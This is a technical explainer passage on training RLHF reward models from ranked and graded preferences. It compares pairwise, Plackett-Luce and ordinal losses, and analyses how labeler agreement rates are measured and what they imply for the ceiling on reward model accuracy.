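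A ranking carries less information when part of the order is easy to predict. If the Mars answer is obviously last, the other three can be ordered in only six ways, so the ranking carries at most 2.6 bits.

Pairs from the same ranking also make a weaker test set than an equal number of pairs from different prompts. A developer could get about 1,000 held-out comparisons from 28 rankings of nine responses, but a single unusual prompt or careless labeler would affect 36 results at once, making the measured accuracy much less certain.

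A single mistake in a ranking can also affect several pairs. If the labeler accidentally puts the simple story last, giving B, C, D, A, three of the six pairs are reversed. In the example, the correct ranking pushed A's score up by 0.72, while the mistaken one pushes it down by 2.28, about three times as much. In a ranking of nine, moving the best answer to the bottom reverses eight pairs. If the labeler had judged each pair separately, one wrong click would have reversed only one pair. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking also reverses only one pair, so mixing up two answers of similar quality does less damage than putting an answer several places from where it belongs.

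The neighboring pairs, A over B, B over C and C over D, fix the whole order, so a developer could train on these three alone. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), which covers reward models for role-play dialogue, describes both this option and training on all six pairs. Training only on neighbors takes less computation and concentrates on fine distinctions, but it may teach the model less about large differences in quality. Training on all six covers the ranking fully, though the extra pairs may not improve accuracy in proportion to their number. In the moon example, using only neighbors would keep B over C, the most useful pair, but lose A over C, which has the second-largest loss.

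### Learning from the best choice or the whole order

Rankings can also train a reward model without being split up. When Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four responses, they used a loss that treats the answer as one choice among four:

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Here $y_b$ is the response the labeler picked. (The published equation omits the minus sign.) With the scores above, the model gives A a 49% chance of being chosen, so the loss is 0.72. Training raises A's score and lowers the others, including the score of B, which the labeler would have put second. The model cannot learn that B should be above C. A choice among four responses carries at most 2 bits of information, less than half the maximum for a full ranking.

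The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to the whole order. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the labeler picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of a ranking is the product of these choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

In the example, A has a 48.6% chance of coming first among the four, B a 34.8% chance of coming first among the remaining three, and C an 88.1% chance of beating D. The ranking's probability is the product of these, 14.9%, which gives a loss of 1.90. The most likely order under the model's scores is A, C, B, D, with a probability of 22.8%. If all the scores were equal, each of the 24 orders would have a probability of 4.2%.

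With two responses, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. With more, its first factor is the best-of-four formula. Here is how each method would push the scores:

| Response | Current score | Six pairs, added up | Plackett-Luce | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | +0.72 | +0.51 | +0.51 |
| B | 0.5 | +0.54 | +0.47 | −0.18 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.88 | −0.75 | −0.29 |
| D | −1.0 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.04 |

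Training on the pairs and training with Plackett-Luce move every score in the same direction and by similar relative amounts. The overall size of the changes matters less, because developers can adjust it through the learning rate.

Plackett-Luce assumes that labelers rank responses from best to worst. A labeler who first rules out the worst response, then the next worst, would produce the same ranking with a probability of 15.6% rather than 14.9%. Plackett-Luce also assumes that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on the other responses in the list, which may not hold if two responses are nearly identical.

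According to Lambert, the Starling models, an early family trained with RLHF, used a Plackett-Luce loss for their reward models.

### Whether the full-ranking loss works better

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two approaches mathematically. It assumes that labelers' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. The second assumption is like training only the last layer of a reward model.

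They proved that both methods find the correct weights as the number of rankings grows, which supports the way OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model. With enough data, however, the full-ranking method is more precise, because splitting a ranking into pairs treats related results as independent and so uses the data less efficiently. The guaranteed accuracy of the pairs method depends on the number of rankings rather than the number of pairs, so longer rankings don't improve the guarantee just by producing more pairs.

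The theorem doesn't give the size of the advantage, but it can be calculated from the paper's variance formulas for evenly matched responses. To estimate the scores equally well, the pairs method needs about 6% more rankings than the full-ranking method when K is 4, and 14% more when K is 9. The pair count also exaggerates the evidence. Six pairs from a ranking of four are worth about 3.6 independent comparisons, and 36 pairs from a ranking of nine are worth about 11.

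In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, which used 10 to 500 rankings, the full-ranking method also had the smaller error, and its advantage grew as the number of options per ranking (K) rose from 4 to 9. But the simulated reward had only three features, and the simulated labelers followed the model perfectly. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options, but some InstructGPT labelers ranked nine.

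Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested the two losses on the same kind of rankings. Their task was controlling a simulated robot arm, and a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, took the place of human labelers. It ranked three, four or five images by how close the robot was to finishing. One reward model learned from the full rankings with Plackett-Luce and another from all the pairs in them. The researchers then trained the robot with each reward model and measured how often it succeeded, averaging five runs:

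| Images ranked | Opening a drawer: Plackett-Luce / pairs | Closing a door: Plackett-Luce / pairs | Pressing a button: Plackett-Luce / pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% / 83% | 40% / 44% | 22% / 36% |
| 4 | 86% / 84% | 48% / 52% | 41% / 45% |
| 5 | 81% / 89% | 54% / 47% | 26% / 7% |

Pairs did better than Plackett-Luce in six of the nine tests. Before correction for the nine comparisons, the only statistically significant difference was Plackett-Luce's lead in pressing a button with five images. After correction, that difference was not significant either. Katkuri and colleagues still take it as a sign that keeping the full ranking can help, but one result out of nine is weak evidence for that. Success rates in individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%, so an advantage of 6% or 14% in data efficiency could not have been detected.

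The experiment also included a reward model trained on single pairs, which succeeded 89%, 39% and 38% of the time on the three tasks. Rankings of five gave the all-pairs model ten times as many comparisons from the same number of requests, but it did no better overall, succeeding 89%, 47% and 7% of the time. The results are noisy, and the vision-language model was instructed to give a complete ranking even when the images were hard to tell apart. Still, the results fit the view that extra pairs from one ranking add much less than one would expect from their number.

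Katkuri and colleagues also describe work by Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), who showed that longer rankings can make learning more efficient if the items are well chosen. In their experiments, splitting rankings into pairs performed better than Plackett-Luce and took less computing power, so a developer who already has rankings has little reason to expect a large gain from switching to Plackett-Luce.

Collecting the whole order instead of only the top choice makes a bigger difference. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) shows that a learner can find a nearly best item with a factor of *m* fewer lists if it learns the top *m* items in order rather than only the winner. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), which used simulated driving and a lunar lander game, learning from full rankings beat learning from the top choice alone,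 and ranking three options worked as well as choosing the best of five. These results compare equal numbers of questions, but a ranking takes more work than a single choice.

Plackett-Luce also lets a method treat a labeling mistake as a mistake in the whole ranking. This matches how careless placements happen, since one slip changes several pairs together. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) takes this approach and trains the policy directly on rankings, without a separate reward model. Its method allows for errors in the recorded order as a whole, rather than correcting each pair separately, and trains the policy for the worst case, in which the responses are ranked from lowest-scoring to highest. For the moon answers, that order is D, B, C, A, which has a probability of about 0.3% under the current scores.

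### Learning from graded preferences

A ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than the next. The simple story might be far better than the one with "trajectory", or only slightly better. Strength ratings show this, but the margin and multiplied losses that Wang and colleagues tested rely on numbers that developers choose in advance.

The ordinal reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns these numbers from the data. It divides the possible score gaps into bands, one for each answer a labeler can give, and learns the thresholds between the bands. With seven possible answers, from "much worse" through "equal" to "much better", there are six thresholds.

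Suppose the thresholds are −3.5, −2, −0.5, 0.5, 2 and 3.5. The gap between A and B is 1.0, which falls in the "slightly better" band. The model allows for some randomness in the labeler's answer, so each band gets a probability:

$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(2-1)-\sigma(0.5-1) = 0.73-0.38 = 0.35$$

The same calculation gives 0.19 for "better", 0.08 for "much better", 0.20 for "equal" and 0.18 for all the answers that favor B combined. If the labeler said "much better", the loss would be large and training would widen the gap. Ties are also usable because "equal" has its own band.

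Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two of NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets and tested each on two benchmarks, for twelve tests in all. They compared the ordinal loss with the margin loss, the multiplied loss and a "soft label" loss, which turns each preference strength into a fixed probability, such as 95% for the strongest. The best version of the ordinal loss, which used the same thresholds for preferences in either direction, beat all three older methods in seven tests, by 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points, and trailed the best of them in the other five by 0.6 to 3.9. Its average score was 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for the multiplied loss, 69.1% for the margin loss and 66.8% for soft labels. A gain of about two points is useful, but a developer can't count on it for any particular model and dataset.

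The ordinal model predicted the strength of a preference better than the older reward models did. On 448 held-out pairs, its prediction was within one level of the labeler's answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best older model with thresholds added after training.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the ordinal model's mistakes were much less severe. On one benchmark, it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a model trained with the ordinary pairwise loss, and its average score gap in the wrong direction was 0.5 instead of 3.8. The drop in errors is easier to interpret than the drop in their size. The ordinal model's training includes a penalty that keeps the thresholds small, because otherwise the loss could keep falling as the scores and thresholds grew together. This penalty probably shrinks all the model's score gaps, including the correct ones, so a gap of 0.5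 in the ordinal model may mean as much as a larger gap in the pairwise model.

*ResponseRank* (2025) uses strength differently, applying Plackett-Luce to comparisons instead of responses. If evidence suggests that the preference for A over D is stronger than the preference for A over B, the model learns to make the score gap between A and D larger, but not by how much. A fixed reference point of zero comes last in the list, so the preferred responses still have to score higher than the rejected ones. With the example's gaps of 2.5 and 1.0, this order has a probability of 56%. A comparison without strength information forms its own list and gets the ordinary pairwise loss, so developers can mix graded and ungraded data.

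## Measuring how often labelers agree

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people, judging independently, choose the same response. Most comparisons get only one label, so teams measure agreement on a smaller set that several people label. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five labelers each, and two of the researchers later answered 100 of those questions themselves. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web and had every labeler judge the same 100 or so pairs of answers. Even when dozens of labelers answer the same 100 questions, a few unusual questions can shift the agreement rate because the sample of questions is small.

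### From labels to a percentage

When several people label the same pair of responses, the usual way to measure agreement is to compare every two labelers' choices. If three people choose A, A and B, one of the three comparisons agrees, so the item scores 33%. If all three choose A, it scores 100%. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), at least three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and they were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs. If each remaining pair scores one third, the average is 71.9%, close to the reported 71.4% agreement. The same labels therefore give a much lower figure for unanimity than for agreement.

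Some teams instead compare each person with a majority. For *HREF*, a benchmark for instruction following, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected four labels for each of 1,752 pairs and checked each label against the most common answer among the other three. The labels matched 67.0% of the time. This method tends to give higher figures than comparing two individuals, because a majority is usually steadier than one person. If every pair were equally contested, HREF's 67% would correspond to about 62% agreement between two individuals. If people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, both methods would give 67%. Leaving aside its few ties, HREF's figure therefore corresponds to between about 62% and 67% agreement between two individuals.

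Ties can make a bigger difference. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had graduate students relabel 720 pairs from a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Two students judged each pair, and they answered "no preference" 20% of the time. Based on the published totals, both students chose the same winner in about 50% of pairs, both had no preference in 9%, only one had a preference in 22%, and they chose opposite winners in 19%. Here is the agreement rate under four ways of counting ties:

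| Rule for ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Only identical answers agree | 59% |
| A tie and a preference count as half an agreement | 70% |
| Leave out any pair that either person calls a tie | 72% |
| A tie agrees with any answer | 81% |

Dsouza and Kovatchev report the lowest and highest of these figures, and the other two can be calculated from their totals. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half an agreement, while Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. If an agreement rate is given without its tie rule, a comparison with another rate can therefore be off by 20 points in either direction.

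### Correcting for chance

Two people who click at random will agree on half of all pairs, but on only a quarter of choices among four responses. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Agreement of 73% on two options works out at (0.73 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.46. Agreement of 60% on four options works out at (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.47. By this measure, the 60% that Ziegler and colleagues found among themselves is about as good as the 73% that later teams found with pairs.

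Even so, equal kappas can reflect different levels of consistency. Suppose two people can both see that the first two moon-landing answers are better than the other two, but can't tell the first two apart or the last two apart. Asked for the best of four, each picks one of the good answers at random, so they agree half the time and kappa is 0.33. If they judge all six pairs instead, they always agree on the four pairs with one good and one poor answer, and half the time on the other two. Their agreement is then 83% and their kappa 0.67, though their ability to judge quality is the same. Choosing the best of four often requires making the hardest comparison in the set, so Ziegler's researchers may have been more consistent than their kappa suggests.

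Chance agreement also depends on labelers' habits. If both labelers choose the response on the left 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pairs by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and observed agreement of 73% gives a kappa of only 0.16. Shuffling the order of the responses keeps chance agreement near 50%. Allowing ties lowers chance agreement. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, chance agreement is about 36% given the students' mix of answers, so 59% strict agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

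When labelers also record how strong their preference is, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. In the quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance between two answers. Wang and colleagues used this version for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). If the distance is calculated directly from these numbers, two labelers who slightly prefer opposite responses (−1 and 1) get the same penalty as two who prefer the same response, one slightly and the other strongly (1 and 3). Because a weighted kappa combines agreement about which response is better with agreement about how much better it is, no simple formula converts it to an agreement rate.

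Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works with any number of labelers, missing labels and different kinds of scale. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For plain choices between two responses, it is usually close to kappa. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time. Alpha was 0.118, and the kappa formula with 50% chance agreement gives 0.12.

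Researchers choose between these measures for different reasons. Dsouza and Kovatchev used alpha to combine four sets of scores, because Cohen's kappa only compares two labelers and Fleiss's kappa, a version for larger groups, isn't normally used for ordered scales. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used Cohen's kappa instead of alpha because its 1,000 labelers rarely judged the same items. That is an odd reason to avoid alpha, which can handle data with many missing ratings.

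Kendall's tau compares whole rankings. It equals the number of pairs that two labelers put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. If one labeler ranks four answers A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, tau is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 73% agreement on pairs gives a tau of 0.46. This is the same as kappa when chance agreement is 50%.

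### OpenAI's figures from 2019 to 2022

The last column of this table shows kappa for each rate, calculated with chance agreement of 25% for Ziegler and colleagues' four-way choices and 50% for the rest.

| Source and material | People compared | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful story endings, best of four | Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 0.49 |
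| | Researcher and labeler | 44 ± 5% | 0.25 |
| | Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries, best of four | Two researchers | 61 ± 5% | 0.48 |
| | Researcher and labeler | 38 ± 5% | 0.17 |
| | Two labelers | 46 ± 2% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, pairs of summaries from one supervised model | Researcher and labeler | 77 ± 2% | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | 73 ± 4% | 0.46 |
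| Stiennon and colleagues, all training data | Researcher and labeler | 73 ± 3% | 0.46 |
| | Two labelers | 72% | 0.44 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, final evaluations | Researcher and labeler | 73 ± 3% | 0.46 |
| | Two labelers | 73 ± 2% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, responses to customers' and labelers' prompts | Two training labelers | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 0.45 |
| | Two held-out labelers | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 0.55 |

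Ziegler and colleagues' paper gives conflicting figures for how often researchers agreed with labelers. The main text gives 38% for story endings and 46% for summaries, but a table in the appendix gives 44% and 38%. The table lists 38% and 46% as the rates at which labelers agreed with each other. The appendix is probably right, because it lists all three kinds of comparison with margins of error, and the numbers in the main text seem to come from the wrong row. Either way, the labelers were much less consistent than the researchers.

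If the appendix is right, labelers judging summaries agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. That would fit the suspicion that some labelers were checking for copied sentences, since people who use the same shortcut will agree with each other even if the shortcut is bad. But the difference is only 8 points, and one of the figures has a margin of 5.

In the table, Stiennon and colleagues' margins are one standard error, while Ouyang and colleagues' are 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same data. As a 95% interval, the 73 ± 4% agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers is roughly 65% to 81%. That range includes the 77% agreement between their labelers and researchers, so there is no good evidence that the labelers agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other. Ouyang and colleagues quote the 73 ± 4% next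 to their own 72.6 ± 1.5%, but the closeness of the two numbers means little because Stiennon and colleagues' figure is much less certain and covers only pairs of summaries from a single model with 1.3 billion parameters.

InstructGPT's held-out labelers agreed with each other 4.7 percentage points more often than the training labelers did, even though only the training labelers had taken OpenAI's screening test. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The margins of error correspond to about 3,400 independent comparisons for the training labelers and 4,000 for the held-out group. If the comparisons came from rankings, they weren't fully independent and the real margins are wider, but chance would still be an unlikely explanation if the margins were twice as wide.

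Where Ouyang and colleagues report the gap, they don't explain it or say whether both groups judged the same responses. The held-out labelers may have had easier pairs, since they compared responses from finished models ranging from the original GPT-3 to the largest InstructGPT, whereas most training comparisons were between responses from supervised models. Screening might also have lowered agreement, because a team chosen partly for its variety may disagree more. Or the unscreened labelers may have relied more on obvious features, such as length, that are easy to agree about. Giving both groups the same pairs would show whether easier pairs explain the gap. Without such a test, the result is weak evidence against screening.

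### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Agreement depends heavily on how much the two responses differ in quality. Suppose labelers agree 90% of the time when one response is clearly better and 50% of the time when the two are about equally good. Overall agreement is then 60% if a quarter of the pairs have a clearly better response and 80% if three quarters do, even though the labelers are equally careful in both cases.

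Stiennon and colleagues found a range almost this wide within a single project. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries were sampled with a lot of randomness from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, which compared a supervised model's summary with one written by a person. Agreement between researchers and labelers ranged from 65% for the least skilled labelers on the hardest pairs to 85% for the most skilled on the easiest.

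When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. They were no longer judging independently, so this isn't an agreement rate in the usual sense. It suggests that they could settle most of their differences by talking, whether because one had missed something or because one persuaded the other.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, shows the effect of difficulty more directly. Three language models first judged pairs of corrected texts. Four people then judged 50 pairs on which the models had all agreed and 50 on which they had split two to one. The people reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs in the first group and 38% in the second. A team can therefore change its agreement rate substantially by using a model to decide which pairs to keep.

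Agreement also varies with the type of request. In Lyu and colleagues' data, people matched the majority 74.3% of the time on reasoning about numbers and 73.8% on extracting information from a text, but only 62.6% on brainstorming and 59.5% on open questions. Agreement was generally higher for requests with a checkable answer. For a brainstorming request, one person may want more ideas and another more detail about each. The responses also came from 32 models of very different quality, so some categories may have had more pairs in which one response was clearly better.

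The question that labelers answer also affects how often they agree. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes two ways of labeling responses from the same round of data collection. When labelers judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When they gave a single overall preference, they agreed 61.7% of the time. To give a single preference, each labeler has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and labelers can weigh them differently even if they see the same strengths and faults.

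People don't always agree with themselves on close pairs either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat some of their comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their original preference in 17 of the 29 cases where it was slight (59%) and in 34 of the other 46 (74%). The sample is small, but participants were about as consistent with themselves as many studies find people to be with each other.

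Dsouza and Kovatchev, by contrast, concluded that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items. Their students both rated the responses one at a time and chose between them in pairs. The items with the largest disagreements in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But each item had only two labels, so a single careless answer can make an easy pair look hard. This would produce a low overlap even if some pairs really were harder than others in both formats.

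### Later datasets and expert labelers

Studies outside the three early OpenAI projects have found agreement rates from just above chance to about 80%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared the choices of Anthropic's researchers with those of crowdworkers who had chatted with the company's models. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 pairs of responses, with the two responses in each pair coming from different models. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, people from the relevant occupations compared finished pieces of work.

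| Source | What people compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Which argument is more persuasive | 56.0% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Chat responses, researchers against crowdworkers | About 63% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Responses to 11 kinds of request, each person against a majority of three | 67.0% |
| *GDPval* | Professional work, judged by experts | 71% |
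| Lv and colleagues | Long research reports, judged by experts | 71.4% |
| Nakano and colleagues | Answers with web references, ties counting half | 73% |
| *TaP* | Responses from two models, ties allowed | Close to 80% |

Anthropic's researchers called their 63% agreement poor compared with OpenAI's results. They hadn't selected crowdworkers for agreement, and judged them mainly on how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations were. They also let crowdworkers use their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful. However, the figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 58% to 68%. The researchers also suspected the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The 63% is therefore an unreliable estimate for the whole dataset, although people often treat the data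 as noisy.

Nakano and colleagues did much more to make judgments consistent. Their full procedure had labelers rate the sources behind each answer, mark how well those sources supported each claim, and compare the answers on several qualities before giving a final preference. Labelers could skip most of these steps 90% of the time, but a comparison still averaged about ten minutes. Labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. These rates are no higher than those Stiennon and colleagues found for short summaries, but checking a referenced answer is harder, and agreement might have been much lower with a quicker procedure.

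The two studies with expert judges also found agreement of about 71%, even though Lv and colleagues' 16 experts all had at least a master's degree and GDPval's graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a task the first time they graded it. Neither study gave the same material to non-experts, so the results don't show whether experts agree more often than other labelers. Lv and colleagues' experts also mostly compared reports of similar quality. The researchers had removed reports with obvious factual errors, muddled citations or shallow reasoning and kept only the two best for each question, because a pair with an obvious winner would teach their model little.

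Several of these figures fall between 71% and 74%, but this is partly a coincidence of different tie rules and different pairs, so it is weak evidence that 73% is a natural constant of human judgment. Removing the weakest responses, as Lv and colleagues did, lowers agreement, while training labelers and dropping ties raise it.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets appear to have much higher agreement than any of these. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs, with specialists judging science questions, code and languages other than English. But the researchers calculated this figure after keeping only the three most similar labels for each pair, as for HelpSteer2-Preference, and removing pairs where even those three were far apart.

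This kind of filtering raises agreement no matter how good the labelers are. If five people each flip a coin to choose between two responses, at least three will choose the same one, so keeping the three most similar labels always gives perfect agreement. HelpSteer's finer scale and smaller groups make the effect less extreme, but it is still large. For the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after they removed outlying labels and the most disputed pairs, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs with no overall preference.

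Only the raw figure describes how consistently people judged, and even that figure depends on which pairs are counted. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.389 for about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs and 0.268 for MultiPref, another dataset with four labels per pair. The HelpSteer2 set it used is larger than the published dataset and may include pairs that the NVIDIA team discarded.

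Filtering also makes it hard to tell whether HelpSteer3's specialists were more consistent than its general labelers. The weighted kappa is 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, compared with 0.896 for general requests. Any difference in the raw labels could have disappeared when the researchers removed the disagreements.

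## What an agreement rate implies for reward model accuracy

A reward model can be more than 73% accurate even if labelers agree only 73% of the time, though people often conclude that it can't. Two labelers may disagree because either of them misread a response or has unusual taste. Accuracy is measured by comparing the model with one labeler at a time, and the model doesn't have to reproduce individual labelers' mistakes.

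Suppose 80 out of 100 labelers prefer the simple moon story to the one with "trajectory". Two labelers chosen at random will both pick the simple story 64% of the time (0.8²) and both pick the other one 4% of the time (0.2²), so they agree 68% of the time. A reward model that scores the simple story higher will match a random labeler 80% of the time. That is the highest accuracy possible on this pair, since a model that scores the other story higher will match only 20% of the time, and it is 12 percentage points above the agreement rate.

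### From an agreement rate to a range of ceilings

If a share $p$ of labelers prefer A, two labelers agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and a reward model's accuracy is at most $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. The agreement rate and this limit are easier to compare in terms of the winner's lead $d$, the difference between the two shares, which is 0.6 for an 80/20 split.

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1+d^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{1+d}{2}$$

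For a whole dataset, an agreement rate of $a$ means that $d^2$ averages $2a-1$. The ceiling depends on the average of $d$ itself, and many different averages fit the same agreement rate. Since $d$ is never more than 1, $d^2$ is never more than $d$, so the ceiling can't be lower than $a$. And since the average of $d$ can't exceed the square root of the average of $d^2$, the ceiling also has an upper limit:

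$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate is consistent with a ceiling on reward model accuracy anywhere from 72.6% to 83.6%. The lowest value applies if labelers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. The highest applies if 83.6% of labelers prefer the same response in every pair.

| Agreement rate, and lowest possible ceiling | Share of unanimous pairs in the lowest case | Highest possible ceiling |
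|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 72.4% |
| 72.6% | 45.2% | 83.6% |
| 77.3% | 54.6% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 80% | 94.7% |

So a good enough model could exceed 73% accuracy in every case except the first, extreme one, where 73% agreement limits accuracy to 73%.

A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so it doesn't lose accuracy through inconsistency. The cap would be right for a model that reproduced a labeler's inconsistency as well as their taste. If that model chose the simple story 80% of the time and the other one 20% of the time, it would match a random labeler 68% of the time, just as another labeler would.

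These formulas assume that labelers choose independently and that each has the same chance of preferring A on a given pair. They also assume no ties, and that agreement and accuracy are measured on the same kind of pairs. Teams often break the last assumption, for example by measuring agreement on a small shared pool and accuracy on everything else.

Richie, Grover and Tsui tested the supposed cap with simulated labelers in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022). Two labelers randomly assigned items to two classes, with probabilities that depended on one feature of the item. Each labeled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labeled the same 100 test items. Over 100 runs, kappa averaged 0.16 between the two labelers and about 0.35 between the labelers and a model trained on their combined labels. With evenly balanced classes, those figures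 correspond to 58% agreement and 67.5% accuracy. The formulas above predict 59% and 67% for this setup.

In a second set of simulations, the labelers had different standards, were more consistent, and used a second feature that was hidden from the model. The model's accuracy still exceeded the agreement rate under a broad range of conditions, but it fell short when the hidden feature mattered enough. A real reward model can also fall short if labelers notice something that it can't detect.

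Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems, in six papers, that had exceeded the agreement between people. They worry that belief in the cap wastes money, because teams stop using a dataset once their models match human agreement. They cite researchers who collected new word-similarity ratings partly because they thought models had reached the cap on the old ones.

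### Which extreme real labels are closer to

Repeated labels can show whether disagreement is concentrated in a few evenly split pairs or spread over all of them, which an agreement rate alone can't. Taking the majority of three labels corrects individual mistakes on a pair that most people would judge the same way. It doesn't help with a unanimous pair or an evenly split one, where the majority of three is as random as a single label.

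Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They don't calculate a ceiling, but the formulas give an expected agreement rate for each extreme. If every pair is equally contested, 72% agreement means each person picks the more popular response 83.2% of the time. A majority of three then picks it 92.5% of the time and agrees with a researcher 78.2% of the time. If the pairs are all either unanimous or evenly split, agreement stays at 72%. The observed 77% is much closer to 78.2% than to 72%.

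The rise from 72% to 77% also narrows the range for the ceiling. A majority of three has a lead of $(3d-d^3)/2$, so its agreement with one more person depends on the averages of $d^2$ and $d^4$. The 72% figure implies that $d^2$ averages 0.44, and the 77% figure then implies that $d^4$ averages 0.24. These averages put the ceiling between 79.8% and 82.5%. At the low end, about a fifth of the pairs are evenly split, and 87% of people favor the same side in each of the rest.

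This calculation treats the researchers as interchangeable with the labelers, which seems reasonable because labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time across the training data and with researchers 72% of the time on the repeated pairs. Sampling error is a bigger problem. Stiennon and colleagues report neither a margin of error nor the number of pairs with three labels. If the true rise was 3 points instead of 5, the ceiling would be between about 76% and 81%.

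The same paper has four more sets of pairs that allow a similar test. For each set, the researchers compared a labeler with another labeler, with the majority of a group of at least three others, and with the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model. The margins are one standard error, and the prediction assumes groups of exactly three.

| Summaries compared | Two labelers | Labeler and majority of others | Prediction if all pairs are equally contested | Labeler and reward model |
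|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3-billion supervised model | 68.6 ± 1.7% | 74.4 ± 2.0% | 74.4% | 70.8 ± 1.8% |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion supervised model | 70.8 ± 2.6% | 73.1 ± 2.9% | 76.9% | 69.7 ± 1.1% |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion model after reinforcement learning | 60.4 ± 5.9% | 66.0 ± 7.6% | 64.5% | 62.3 ± 2.1% |
| News, 6.7-billion supervised model | 66.9 ± 4.3% | 74.5 ± 6.8% | 72.5% | 66.5 ± 1.3% |

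The majority predicted a labeler's choice better than a single labeler did in all four sets. In three of them, it did at least as well as the equally contested case predicts. The errors are large, especially in the last two rows, and groups of more than three would raise the predictions. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all disagreement comes from evenly split pairs. Even without a formula, it's clear that 68.6% agreement isn't a cap on prediction accuracy if the majority of other people can predict a labeler's choice 74.4% of the time.

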